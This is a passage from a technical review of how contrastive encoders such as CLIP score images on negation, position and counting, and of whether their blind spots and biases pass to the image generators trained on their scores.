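Under Kang and colleagues' requirements, the vector for "not x" is exactly opposite the vector for "x". Since (−x)·(−y) = x·y, "no car" and "no ball" are then no more alike than "car" and "ball". They should be more alike, because both are true of most images. Kang and colleagues argue similarly that representing where objects are in the frame conflicts with representing how they are placed relative to each other. They leave out counting, but their first step suggests that it is difficult too, because adding four identical stop-sign vectors and rescaling the sum to length one gives the vector for a single sign.

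The proof assumes that the combined image lies at the best point for the objects alone, which is a stricter condition than the task requires. It excludes an encoder that tells the two colour pairings apart by a small extra component, even though the combined image could still lie much closer to "car" and "ball" than to anything else. Kang and colleagues tested the effect of adding random noise and found that the two vectors remain almost parallel, but the extra component in a trained encoder need not be random.

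Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, give a counterexample for attributes such as colour and shape. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with several objects. Given enough combinations in training, the encoders learned both which properties were present and which belonged together, even for combinations they had never seen. The encoders still produced one vector per input, and the vectors were still compared by cosine. The vectors combined properties by something closer to multiplication than addition, so "red" contributed differently depending on the shape it came with.

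Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of two object vectors, as Kang and colleagues' first step predicts. But a classifier trained on the image vectors alone, or on the text vectors alone, can still recover which properties belong to the same object. The image and text encoders each seem to have memorised combinations in their own way instead of learning a rule that both could share, so the cosine between image and text doesn't show whether those combinations match. The limit therefore comes from training rather than geometry, at least for these synthetic scenes. The experiments don't settle whether position or negation could be learned in the same way.

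### Attempts to repair negation

If the only problem were a lack of captions that state absences, training on such captions should fix negation. If the loss were also at fault, the training would also need near-identical captions with opposite meanings. If Kang and colleagues were right about the geometry, only a different way of computing the score would help.

Pokhrel and colleagues collected results for all these kinds of repairs on the COCO questions from NegBench, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. Some figures come from the original papers and others from Pokhrel and colleagues' own runs, so small differences mean little.

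| Repair to CLIP | What it changes | True caption affirms | True caption only denies | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.1 | 6.8 | 39.3 |
| NegCLIP | Training, with altered captions as hard negatives | 49.2 | 13.9 | 26.8 |
| CoN-CLIP | Training, with negated captions | 15.6 | 32.9 | 24.4 |
| NegFull | Training, with synthetic negated captions | 73.1 | 33.2 | 54.2 |
| DCSM | Score, from separate words and image patches | 71.2 | 6.6 | 48.6 |
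| SpaceVLM | Score, treating a negated concept as a region | 77.4 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| NAES, each caption alone | Score, checking separately for the denied object | 76.8 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| NAES, captions compared | The same, using the rival captions | 76.6 | 84.5 | 78.7 |

Retraining brought accuracy on pure denials to at most 33.2%, not far above guessing. CoN-CLIP did almost as well on denials but lost most of its ability to pick affirmative captions. According to Sammani and colleagues, CoN-CLIP gives every negated caption nearly the same vector, whatever the caption denies.

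In Sammani and colleagues' check of search results, described earlier, NegCLIP's top image both fitted the scene and lacked the excluded object 53% of the time, up from 40% for plain CLIP. The gain came mainly from finding the right scene more often, rather than from handling negation better. When the scene was right, the excluded object was absent in about 86% of cases, almost the same share as for CLIP.

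Some changes to the score have worked much better. Kang and colleagues' own fix, DCSM, compares every word with every patch of the image and passes the resulting table of cosines to a small trained network. On What'sUp it raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7%. Retraining CLIP on the same synthetic data, or training a small network on CLIP's two final vectors, left accuracy near chance. But on pure denials, DCSM did no better than unmodified CLIP. Kang and colleagues suspect that the narrow templates of their training captions are the cause.

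NAES, the method from Pokhrel and colleagues, relies less on CLIP to interpret language. Given "a kitchen with no toaster", a small text model cuts out "no toaster". CLIP scores the image against "a kitchen" and separately for signs of a toaster, which lower the result. CLIP only has to detect toasters, because another program interprets the "no". The method is less suited to denials such as "a skier not looking at the camera", where detecting the skier doesn't show whether the caption is true. Its best score also depends on comparing rival captions, which a judge with one prompt and two images doesn't have, so the version that scores each caption alone is a better guide to what a judge could gain.

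CLIP's text encoder registers negation at some stage. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) traced which parts of it respond to negation. Sammani and colleagues trained a classifier on its intermediate layers to tell 4,000 ordinary captions from negated versions, and it was at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer. The classifier could succeed by detecting a word such as "no", so this doesn't show that the encoder represents what the word applies to. But shifting the encoder's internal values in the direction the classifier had found raised the share of suitable top results for short negated searches from 45% to 54%, compared with 53% for an encoder retrained on 12 million examples. The signal is weaker in the last layers, and in the finished vectors the affirmative and negated versions of a sentence lie close together, as *Not Just What's There*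 (2026) also shows.

### Missing from the encoder or only from the score

An image encoder computes features for many small patches, then pools them into one vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that pooling can lose information about position, and that this information can also survive in a part of the vector that no caption matches.

The image vectors for the What'sUp photographs do contain left-right information. A classifier trained on the part of each vector that reverses when the photograph is mirrored told left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. A search of a million captions for each of ten encoders tested whether the cosine had failed on these photographs only because of the wording. Nine encoders stayed near chance. For the tenth, the search found a caption that worked about 68% of the time, but it began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on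 the left-hand side", which no user would write.

In other images, pooling does lose the information. In the synthetic scenes, the pooled vector showed almost perfectly whether two objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the ten encoders it didn't show which object was where, although the patch features did. In cluttered everyday photographs, too, a classifier trained on the pooled vector did no better than chance at telling left from right, while one trained on the patch features was about 74% accurate.

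Mostajabdaveh and Zhou read the patches with a simple calculation that needs no training. For "a dog to the left of a sofa", it measures how well each patch matches "dog" and uses those values to find the dog's average horizontal position, then does the same for the sofa and compares the two positions. In a search of 118,287 photographs, this method ranked the requested arrangement above the reverse 81% to 96% of the time, against 51% to 53% for the cosine. The calculation needs the objects and the relation as separate inputs. When an automatic parser was used to identify them in freely worded requests, average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%, mostly because the parser found no relation in many of the requests.

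An embedding judge can't use information that the cosine doesn't capture. But a developer may be able to get better labels from the same encoder by reading its patch-level outputs or checking separately for excluded objects.

A generative judge built on a CLIP image encoder does not necessarily have all of CLIP's blind spots. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on such an encoder, uses the patch features instead of the single pooled vector. In Kamath and colleagues' tests on the What'sUp photographs, the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 chose the right caption 61.7% of the time, while the CLIP models scored between 26% and 31%.

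## The case that a judge's blind spots pass to the model it trains

An embedding judge chooses almost at random between two images that differ only in which side the dog is on, and it tends to choose wrongly when a prompt says to leave something out. Training a student model on thousands of such choices could plausibly give it the same weaknesses. The argument that it does rests partly on algebra showing how any judge changes the odds of any error, and partly on experiments in which student models acquired their judges' preferences.

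### How a score changes the odds

Rafailov and colleagues' formula, given earlier, links a reward to the best student that training on it could produce. Rearranged, it reads

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

As before, π₀ and π describe the student before and after training, and β is the weight of the drift penalty. Z is the number that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Training multiplies each image's old probability by a weight that rises with its score, and a smaller β makes a given difference in score matter more.

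Now divide the possible images for a prompt into correct and incorrect ones. Suppose for the moment that every correct image scores r₁ and every incorrect one r₀. Training multiplies the total probability of the correct images by exp(r₁/β)/Z and that of the incorrect ones by exp(r₀/β)/Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z. If Δr stands for the gap r₁ − r₀, then

odds of a correct image after training = odds before × exp( Δr / β )

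A student that draws four stop signs correctly 30% of the time starts with odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. With β = 0.1, three different judges would have these effects:

| Δr | Odds multiplied by | Odds after training | Correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 2.72 | 1.16 | 54% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| −0.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 14% |

A judge with a gap of zero ignores the number of signs. The student may change in many other ways, but it miscounts as often as before. This is the case where random votes cancel out. A judge with a negative gap favours something that tends to accompany the error, so training amplifies the error.

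A judge can lower the share of correct images without favouring any number of signs. Suppose it scores only looks, and the student's crowded five-sign images happen to look slightly better than its four-sign images, by 0.05 on average. Then Δr is −0.05 and the share of correct images falls from 30% to 21%. This is the most direct way a blind spot could do damage, because a judge that can't detect an error can't penalise it when it comes with something attractive.

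Real scores vary within each group. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case for language models, where the error is agreeing with a user's false belief. It replaces exp(r₁/β) and exp(r₀/β) with the averages of exp(r/β) over the correct and incorrect outputs, respectively, weighted by how often the model produces each output before training. High scores dominate these averages. If all correct images scored 0.5, while half the incorrect ones scored 0.4 and half 0.6, the two groups would have the same mean score. But with β = 0.1, the share of correct images would still fall from 30% to 22%, so equal means are not enough for true neglect.

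Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the shift depends on how uncertain the model was initially. The judge with a gap of −0.1 would lower the accuracy of a student that is right 99% of the time only to 97%, but would lower the stop-sign student's from 30% to 14%. Reducing β loosens the restraint and makes the damage worse, so halving it to 0.05 would leave the stop-sign student right about 5% of the time. In their experiments with language models, reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration.

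Δr depends on both the judge and the student, because the averages are taken over the student's own outputs. A judge that reliably gives a lower score to an image with one sign instead of four may have a useful gap while the student makes large mistakes, but almost no gap once the student's mistakes have shrunk to a single extra sign.

### Properties that a judge ignores

The tests of contrastive encoders suggest that Δr should be close to zero for left and right, is probably positive but small for small differences in number, and may be negative for negation. Scorers tuned on human choices don't necessarily do much better. Su and colleagues found that even HPSv3 got only 62.7% of the CVBench counting questions right, where guessing gives 50%.

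Best-of-n selection shows such small gaps directly because it doesn't change the student. Shapira and colleagues show that it follows a similar rule, but with an image's rank among the student's outputs in place of its score. If correct and incorrect images rank equally well, selection doesn't change the share of correct ones.

Bhatnagar measured this in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. A single image was correct 41.2% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 with CLIPScore raised this to 47.2%, and with PickScore to 46.5%. A picker that always found a correct image when there was one would have reached 75.6%, so the two scorers each captured about a sixth of the possible gain. A vision-language model that answered one yes-or-no question about each image reached 58.8%, about half of the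 possible gain. An image counted as correct only if both an object detector and another vision-language model passed it, which may have helped the vision-language picker a little.

Overall, CLIPScore and PickScore are close to neglect on these prompts, with a slight lean in the right direction. This average can hide negative gaps on particular kinds of prompt.

Training on preference-tuned scorers also did little to change how well a model depicts relations between objects. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on either HPSv3 or PickScore and tested the trained models on two benchmarks, each with short and long prompts. Across the four tests, HPSv3 changed the score for relations by between −2.6 and +1.0 points, and PickScore changed it by between −1.1 and +2.6. The training was strong enough to change other abilities substantially,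 since HPSv3 raised the score for rendering written text on one benchmark by 16 points with short prompts and 20 with long ones. The small changes in the relations scores are what one would expect if the scorers neglect relations.

### What different rewards improve and damage

Hong and colleagues, who found over-saturated colours in one student and plain, centred objects in another, also tracked a wider range of abilities during training. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate images. The rewards came from HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Most runs lasted about 3,000 steps.

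Each reward mainly improved the scores closest to it. The small student's scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell when the detector or the alignment model was the reward. When HPS was the reward, the student's preference and aesthetic scores rose but its detector and alignment scores fell, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed unrealistic.

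Under every reward, the student models produced images with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the judges could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a sound image with a faulty one for the same prompt. A judge got one point for scoring the sound image higher and half a point for a tie.

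HPS scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it hardly distinguished faulty images from sound ones. ImageReward, a scorer tuned on human rankings, did best among the existing judges, with 0.68. The detector scored only 0.58 and the alignment model 0.56, mainly because they gave tied scores to about seven pairs in ten. A predictor of aesthetic quality scored 0.42, which means it chose the faulty image more often than the sound one.

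Hong and colleagues then built a judge to cover this blind spot. They asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used about 200 example images to refine the wording of the question. This artifact reward scored 0.80 on the pairs. By its measure, none of the existing rewards had meaningfully reduced faults during training. The table shows the results of adding the artifact reward to each of the three rewards. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, graded how well the images matched their prompts (consistency) and how realistic they looked.

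| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| HPS + artifact reward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Detector + artifact reward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.630 |
| Alignment model | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
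| Alignment model + artifact reward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.467 | 0.636 |

Adding the artifact reward raised realism in every pairing, by 0.06 to 0.19. The student and the main reward stayed the same, so the extra judge must account for the improvement. However, the grader is also a vision-language model and may share some of that judge's preferences.

The small student complicates the case. Training on HPS made its images more realistic, even though HPS could hardly tell sound images from faulty ones. The same reward made the larger student's images less realistic and slightly less faithful to their prompts. This difference would make sense if Δr depends on the student. Many of the small model's failures were probably bad enough for HPS to give them lower scores, while the larger model's failures were too subtle for HPS to detect, so HPS's preference for vivid colour had more influence on the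 outcome. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The larger student trained on HPS is the closest case to an inherited blind spot in the strict sense. Its realism fell when it was trained on HPS scores alone, and rose well above the starting point when a judge of faults was added. But realism also covers saturated colours, which HPS rewards, so the fall could come from that reward rather than from the faults HPS misses.

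### Demographic preferences

The clearest demonstrations involve preferences that nothing in the prompt justifies. *Bias at the End of the Score*, a 2026 audit by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, first measured such preferences in the judges and then examined how optimisation affected images.

They scored matched sets of images that differed mainly in the perceived race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest", so the preference didn't come from linking White faces with flattering descriptions. Gender gaps were largest for prompts that named an occupation. For these prompts, faces tended to score higher when they matched the gender that holds most of those jobs in American employment statistics.

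For the second part, Abdel Magid and colleagues kept the image generators fixed. They first looked for random starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", which mentions neither race nor gender. They then adjusted that noise in 100 small steps to raise a judge's score, and used a classifier to record the person's apparent race before and after.

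When images were optimised to raise their HPS score, an average of 89.2% of Asian, Black and Latino subjects came out as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Optimisation alone can change a face, so the audit included a control that rewarded only fine detail in the image. Averaged in the same way, the control turned about 20% of these subjects White, and PickScore about 21%. HPS and ImageReward, the two judges with the strongest measured preference for White faces, thus had by far the largest effect. Lowering the HPS score instead of raising it cut the share of Black subjects who came out as White from 86.1% to 23.6%.

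PickScore had a different bias. Optimising for it raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, even though the prompts described ordinary scenes such as a person riding a bike. The increase was 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones.

These results show which way a judge's score pushes an image, but the generators' weights never changed, so no student model learned from the scores. The race classifier also relied on CLIP, one of the judges under study. It used CLIP's image encoder to compare each image with portraits of people who had stated their own race.

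Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, fine-tuned copies of a video generator to raise the scores that different judges gave to the video frames. The test prompts described a person of a stated ethnicity but unstated gender doing one of 42 things, such as baking or fishing. To measure each judge's own preference, they compared its average scores for images of men and of women doing the same thing, in units of the scores' standard deviation. The shares of men below are converted from their index of gender balance.

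| Judge | Judge's preference (positive means men) | Men in the student's videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that labels cause the change. Cai and colleagues took 2.94 million pairs of images that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender. They trained one judge on labels that always favoured the man and another on labels that always favoured the woman, then used each judge to train a copy of the same student by the same method. The two students ended 33 percentage points apart.

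The direction of the judge's preference predicts the direction of the student's shift in all five cases, but the size of the preference doesn't predict the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 barely favoured women, yet training on its scores cut the odds of a man appearing from about 9 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, a larger shift than the judge built to favour women produced. Under the odds formula, a judge so close to neutral should leave the student almost unchanged unless the training is very strong. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Cai and colleagues measured the judges on images from a different generator, where men and women may differ in other ways that affect the score. A developer who tests a judge on a standard set of images could therefore miss a preference that matters for a particular student.

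In language models, traits can pass even through labels that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased judges passed their bias to neutral students through binary choices alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the same effect in GRPO. Its judge was a copy of the student's base model that favoured one animal, and it scored lists of invented words or numbers. A CLIP scorer and an image generator are very different networks, so it is unclear whether anything similar happens between them.

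### Taste against the prompt

A judge's taste for attractive faces can contradict the prompt, whereas a doctor's race is not an error when the prompt leaves it open. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank face images, including pairs of real photographs. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. When the researchers edited faces one attribute at a time, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and one other preference-tuned scorer.

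They then optimised the starting noise for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using HPSv2.1 as the judge. PixArt-α followed the prompt well at first, and a separate model estimated the average attractiveness of its faces at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimisation raised this to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. Δr is negative among images for this prompt because those that ignore "unattractive" score higher. Fine-tuning moves students the same way. After three epochs of training on HPSv2.1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 also drew more attractive faces for ordinary prompts.

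Judges have blind spots beyond faces. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic bias in scorers, compared HPSv3's scores for photographs with deliberately unappealing qualities and clean images that missed the theme. The clean images scored higher, even when the prompt specified the unappealing qualities. In Kao and colleagues' experiment, one test prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the student added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

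### Whether this amounts to inherited miscounting

Neglect doesn't make the student worse, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of an inherited blind spot, but the student misses the improvement a better judge would have produced. A judge with a gap of +0.1 would have raised the stop-sign student from 30% to 54%, and the developer pays for a training run either way. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a purpose-built scorer of spatial relations can make this kind of difference in practice.

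As preference training improves what the labels reward, it may also worsen a property they ignore. This may have happened to Hong and colleagues' small student, whose detector scores fell as its HPS score rose. However, GPT-4o rated the same kind of student as more faithful to its prompts than the original model, on a different set of prompts. The two graders may have tested different abilities, so it's unclear from the study whether the student became worse at drawing what a prompt asks for.

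A more serious difficulty is that most of the harm in these experiments comes from features that judges detect well and overrate: saturated colour, pretty faces, White subjects and men. This is strong evidence that a judge's preferences pass to its student, but only indirect evidence about blind spots such as number, because it leaves open whether miscounted images have some other feature that raises the judge's score. The link is most plausible for negation, where showing the excluded object raises the cosine. For left and right, neglect is more likely, because there is no obvious reason why an image with the dog on the wrong side should look better overall. Number could go either way, since judges might score crowded images higher or mark them down as cluttered. None of these studies trained students on judges that differed only in their ability to count.

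The algebra is also limited because it treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the best possible student, whereas a real student uses the same weights for every prompt. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the version that Liu and colleagues had trained on their detector-based reward. If training multiplied the odds of a correct image by one fixed factor, every prompt should show a similar rise. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but 69% of the variation between prompts was more than chance in sampling the images could explain. A single factor also predicted that 61.5% of the trained model's images would be correct, but 68.0% were. Some of this mismatch could arise because the gap in the detector's scores differs from prompt to prompt.

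Other results are harder to explain that way. The trained model had seen none of the test prompts, and 140 of them named objects that its reward could not recognise. On those 140 prompts, the share of correct images rose from 67.1% to 92.8%. The model had evidently learned something general about drawing what a prompt asks for and applied it to objects the reward could not judge. Good labels on some prompts can thus improve results on others. A weak judge may therefore improve a model more than the judge's own accuracy suggests, as a contrary result from a training method called Mask-GRPO indicates.

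## The case that a weak judge can still teach what it judges badly

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains in number and position from training an image generator on CLIP's scores, even though CLIP judges both badly. The paper applies GRPO to Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter image generator, and calls the method Mask-GRPO. Show-o represents an image as a grid of tokens, all hidden at first. At each step it predicts every hidden token at once, keeps the most probable predictions and hides the others again, until the grid is full.

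For each training prompt, Show-o generated six images and CLIP scored them. The prompts came from LAION, and none resembled the prompts in GenEval, the benchmark Luo and colleagues used to test the student. GenEval checks objects, counts and positions with an object detector, and uses a CLIP model only in its two colour tasks, to classify the colours of the detected objects.

| GenEval task | Show-o | After training on CLIP's scores |
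|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Colours | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.53 | 0.73 |

After training, Show-o did about as well on counting and position as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a model six times its size. If a judge's weaknesses simply passed to the model it trains, Show-o's scores on both skills should have stayed the same or fallen.

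### Relative correctness

Luo and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's use of relative rather than raw scores. CLIP therefore only has to score images that are closer to showing four vases a little higher than the rest, without determining whether any image shows four. Luo and colleagues call this relative correctness.

To check this, they wrote ten prompts such as "a photo of four vases" and generated a correct image for each. They then scored every image against its own caption, with the right number N, and against captions that named N/2 and 2N objects. CLIP gave the right caption the highest score all ten times. The scores averaged 36.2 for the right number, 31.0 for half of it and 31.7 for double. (The paper prints 35.2 for the right number, but its ten scores average 36.2.)

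CLIP scored the correct word higher when comparing "two" with "four" for all four images of two objects and all five images of four objects. A lean towards common phrases could not alone produce these results, because it would favour the same word every time.

The check is easier than the judge's task in training, though. Halving or doubling a number is a large change, and the check doesn't include N + 1 or N − 1. In training, an image of four vases often competes with images of three or five, and CLIP's wrong answers on CountBench were off by only about 1.5 on average. The check also varies the caption and keeps the image, whereas training keeps the caption and varies the images. Images for one prompt differ in light, framing and style as well as number, and all of these can change the score. Among the ten correct images, the score for the right caption ranged from 33.0 to 39.0, a spread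 larger than the average drop from halving or doubling the number. Those images show different objects, so the spread within a single prompt may be smaller, but it could still hide the effect of one extra vase.

The check confirms that CLIP can detect large errors in number, which may have been enough to teach counting. Show-o got half the counting prompts wrong before training, and some of those errors were probably large. When a prompt asks for four vases, a CLIP judge can push the student away from generating two or eight. It should help less as the remaining errors shrink to a single vase. Luo and colleagues describe CLIP as too narrow and inaccurate to support much further improvement.

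Relative correctness explains the gain in position less well, because encoders do no better than chance at telling left from right even when comparing two images against one caption. Part of the gain could come from the presence of both objects, which CLIP judges well. A position prompt names two objects, and an image missing either one fails. Show-o drew both objects for 52% of the two-object prompts before training and for 90% afterwards. If the rates were similar on the position prompts, then among images with both objects, the share with the right arrangement rose from about 21% to 39%. Had that share stayed at 21%, the position score would have reached only 0.19. Drawing both objects more often would therefore account for roughly a third of the rise in position and, by the same arithmetic, two-thirds of the rise in assigning colours to two objects.

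The rest of the position gain has no clear source. The detector may locate objects more easily when they are clearly separated, and some encoders do slightly better than chance on vertical arrangements. Cleaner images could also improve counting scores, since a detector is likely to miscount vases that blur together. Luo and colleagues did not train a copy of Show-o on random scores, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on CLIP's judgment. They did train one on ImageReward, but graded it only with ImageReward.

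### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

A judge that is often wrong can still teach if its errors are random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work out the case in which each preference label flips with the same probability ε. If an error-free judge would prefer output a to output b with probability p, the noisy labels prefer a with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

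Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). As long as ε is below one half, the noisy preference is on the same side of one half as the true preference, but closer to one half. With ε = 0.3, for example, a preference of 90% becomes 66%. In Bradley and Terry's formula, a's lead over b shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66, so the student still learns to prefer a, but less strongly.

More data can make up for the lost force. Chowdhury and colleagues adapt the DPO loss to a known flip rate and prove, for a simplified class of models, that the error of the trained student is at most of the order of

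[1 / (1 − 2ε)] · √(d / n)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of pairs. On the counting questions from CVBench, CLIP was right 57.8% of the time. If its errors there were random flips, ε would be 0.422 and the first factor about 6.4, so the same guarantee would need about 41 times as many pairs as clean labels. Ordinary DPO doesn't correct for flips, and in experiments with language models Chowdhury and colleagues found that its performance dropped significantly when the flip rate was high.

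A judge that is right only slightly more than half the time can still give a reliable majority over enough independent pairs. A judge with 57.8% accuracy labels more than half the pairs correctly in about 93% of sets of 100. At 52% accuracy, that figure is only 62%, but it exceeds 99.9% with sets of 10,000. Averaging doesn't help a judge that scores 48.9% on a test. Its true accuracy is probably close to one half, in which case extra pairs add no information. If its true accuracy were 48.9%, extra pairs would make the majority less reliable, and it would be right in only about 1% of sets of 10,000.

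In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find a similar threshold in reinforcement learning for language models, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. They define J as the share of right answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. When J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. At zero, training favours neither kind of answer, and below zero, wrong answers take over. A checker that passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a J of 0.1, so in this model it would eventually teach the right answer.

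Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the odds formula has the same threshold, because even a small gap in score can keep moving the student. This may help explain why, in Luo and colleagues' results, Show-o reached 0.73 on GenEval without the penalty but only 0.62 with it. They attribute the difference to the penalty stopping a small model from exploring.

Discarding groups of images that CLIP scored almost equally also helped a good deal. If the spread of scores in a group fell in the lowest tenth of those seen so far, the program drew a new group. Training without this filter reached only 0.60. GRPO would otherwise give these near-ties as much influence as clear differences, even though a weak judge's ranking is least likely to be meaningful when the scores are close.

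These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent of what the images show. Suppose instead that a judge favours crowded images, and that each pair contains a correct image and one with the wrong number of stop signs, too few in half the pairs and too many in the other half. The judge might be right 95% of the time when the wrong image has too few signs and 20.6% of the time when it has too many. Its accuracy is again 57.8%, but most of its errors favour the image with more signs. With more pairs, the student would learn more firmly to add signs, which would help if it usually draws too few and harm it if it usually draws too many.

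The judge's accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to predict what a student will learn about number. An embedding judge's errors on negation also tend to go in one direction, so a larger dataset would strengthen them.

### Captions that CLIP ranked

In image captioning, the judge instead compares two texts for one image. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) used a contrastive encoder as the judge to train vision-language models that had often described things an image did not contain.

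Ouali and colleagues first tested whether CLIP could tell true captions from false ones. GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 detailed captions in three ways: adding an object, changing an attribute or changing a relation. The researchers kept only the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5, one of the students, gave a higher probability than the true ones. That left 61 with an invented object, 76 with a false attribute and 119 with a false relation. CLIP scored the true caption higher 83% of the time for invented objects and 59% of the time for the type of error it handled worst. With so few captions, 59% is hard to distinguish from guessing. But the student had been wrong about all of these captions, so even a modestly accurate judge could correct it, as long as the judge made different errors.

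Ouali and colleagues built the training pairs by having small vision-language models describe images from a pool of 2.9 million in response to several prompts. A large CLIP-type encoder, ViT-H/14 DFN, scored each caption by its cosine similarity to the image. They dropped captions with low scores. They also dropped long captions, because CLIP was trained mainly on short texts. Two captions could form a pair only if they had similar lengths and their scores differed by more than a set margin. For each image, they kept the eligible pair with the largest score difference.

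The final set held 750,000 pairs, 50,000 of them answers to questions. A language model wrote the right and wrong answers in those pairs, and CLIP only filtered them. The margin rule probably made the caption labels more reliable than the test of false captions suggests, because a wide score gap is most likely when one caption names the wrong object, the kind of error CLIP detects best.

Ouali and colleagues then trained each student on these pairs with DPO. They measured hallucination with AMBER, a benchmark that combines free descriptions of images with yes-or-no questions about them. They compared the results with those of HA-DPO, an earlier method that built its pairs with GPT-4.

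| LLaVA-1.5 7B | AMBER score | Invented objects, % of objects mentioned | Descriptions with a hallucination, % | Objects in the image that it mentions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 83.5 | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| HA-DPO | 86.7 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 33.6 |
| CLIP-DPO | 89.6 | 3.7 | 16.6 | 47.8 |

The student trained on CLIP's rankings invented half as many objects without saying much less about the image. The student trained on GPT-4's pairs produced fewer descriptions with hallucinations, but this seems to be partly because it mentioned fewer objects. The two methods used different images and made pairs differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

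The improvement is also greatest where CLIP is strongest. CLIP-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy at naming the main object in a photograph from 40.0% to 47.4% across nine collections, while HA-DPO left it at 39.7%. Ouali and colleagues report no separate AMBER score for relations. On GQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts about an image, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 62.0 to 59.3 after CLIP-DPO, although three other students hardly changed. These results are stronger evidence that students learn what their judge does well than that they can learn what it does badly.

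Whether the student improved depended on which encoder was the judge. Ouali and colleagues repeated the procedure with four judges and one small student, MobileVLM-v2 1.7B, which scored 81.4 on AMBER before preference training. Three of the judges raised its score: ViT-H/14 DFN to 85.3, SigLIP to 85.0 and a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION to 84.3. OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-L/14 lowered it to 79.8. The drop is more plausibly due to systematic error in the labels than to a shortage of them, which is unlikely given the 750,000 pairs in the main experiment. However, the student's own vision encoder is also a version of that ViT-L/14. The filtering cut-offs could matter too, because each encoder's cosine similarities fall in a different range.

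### Sounds that CLAP ranked

CLAP, a contrastive encoder used in audio generation, compares a recording with a text as CLIP compares an image with one. It appears to share CLIP's main weakness. *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that CLAP behaves like a bag of words and handles the order and combination of sounds poorly.

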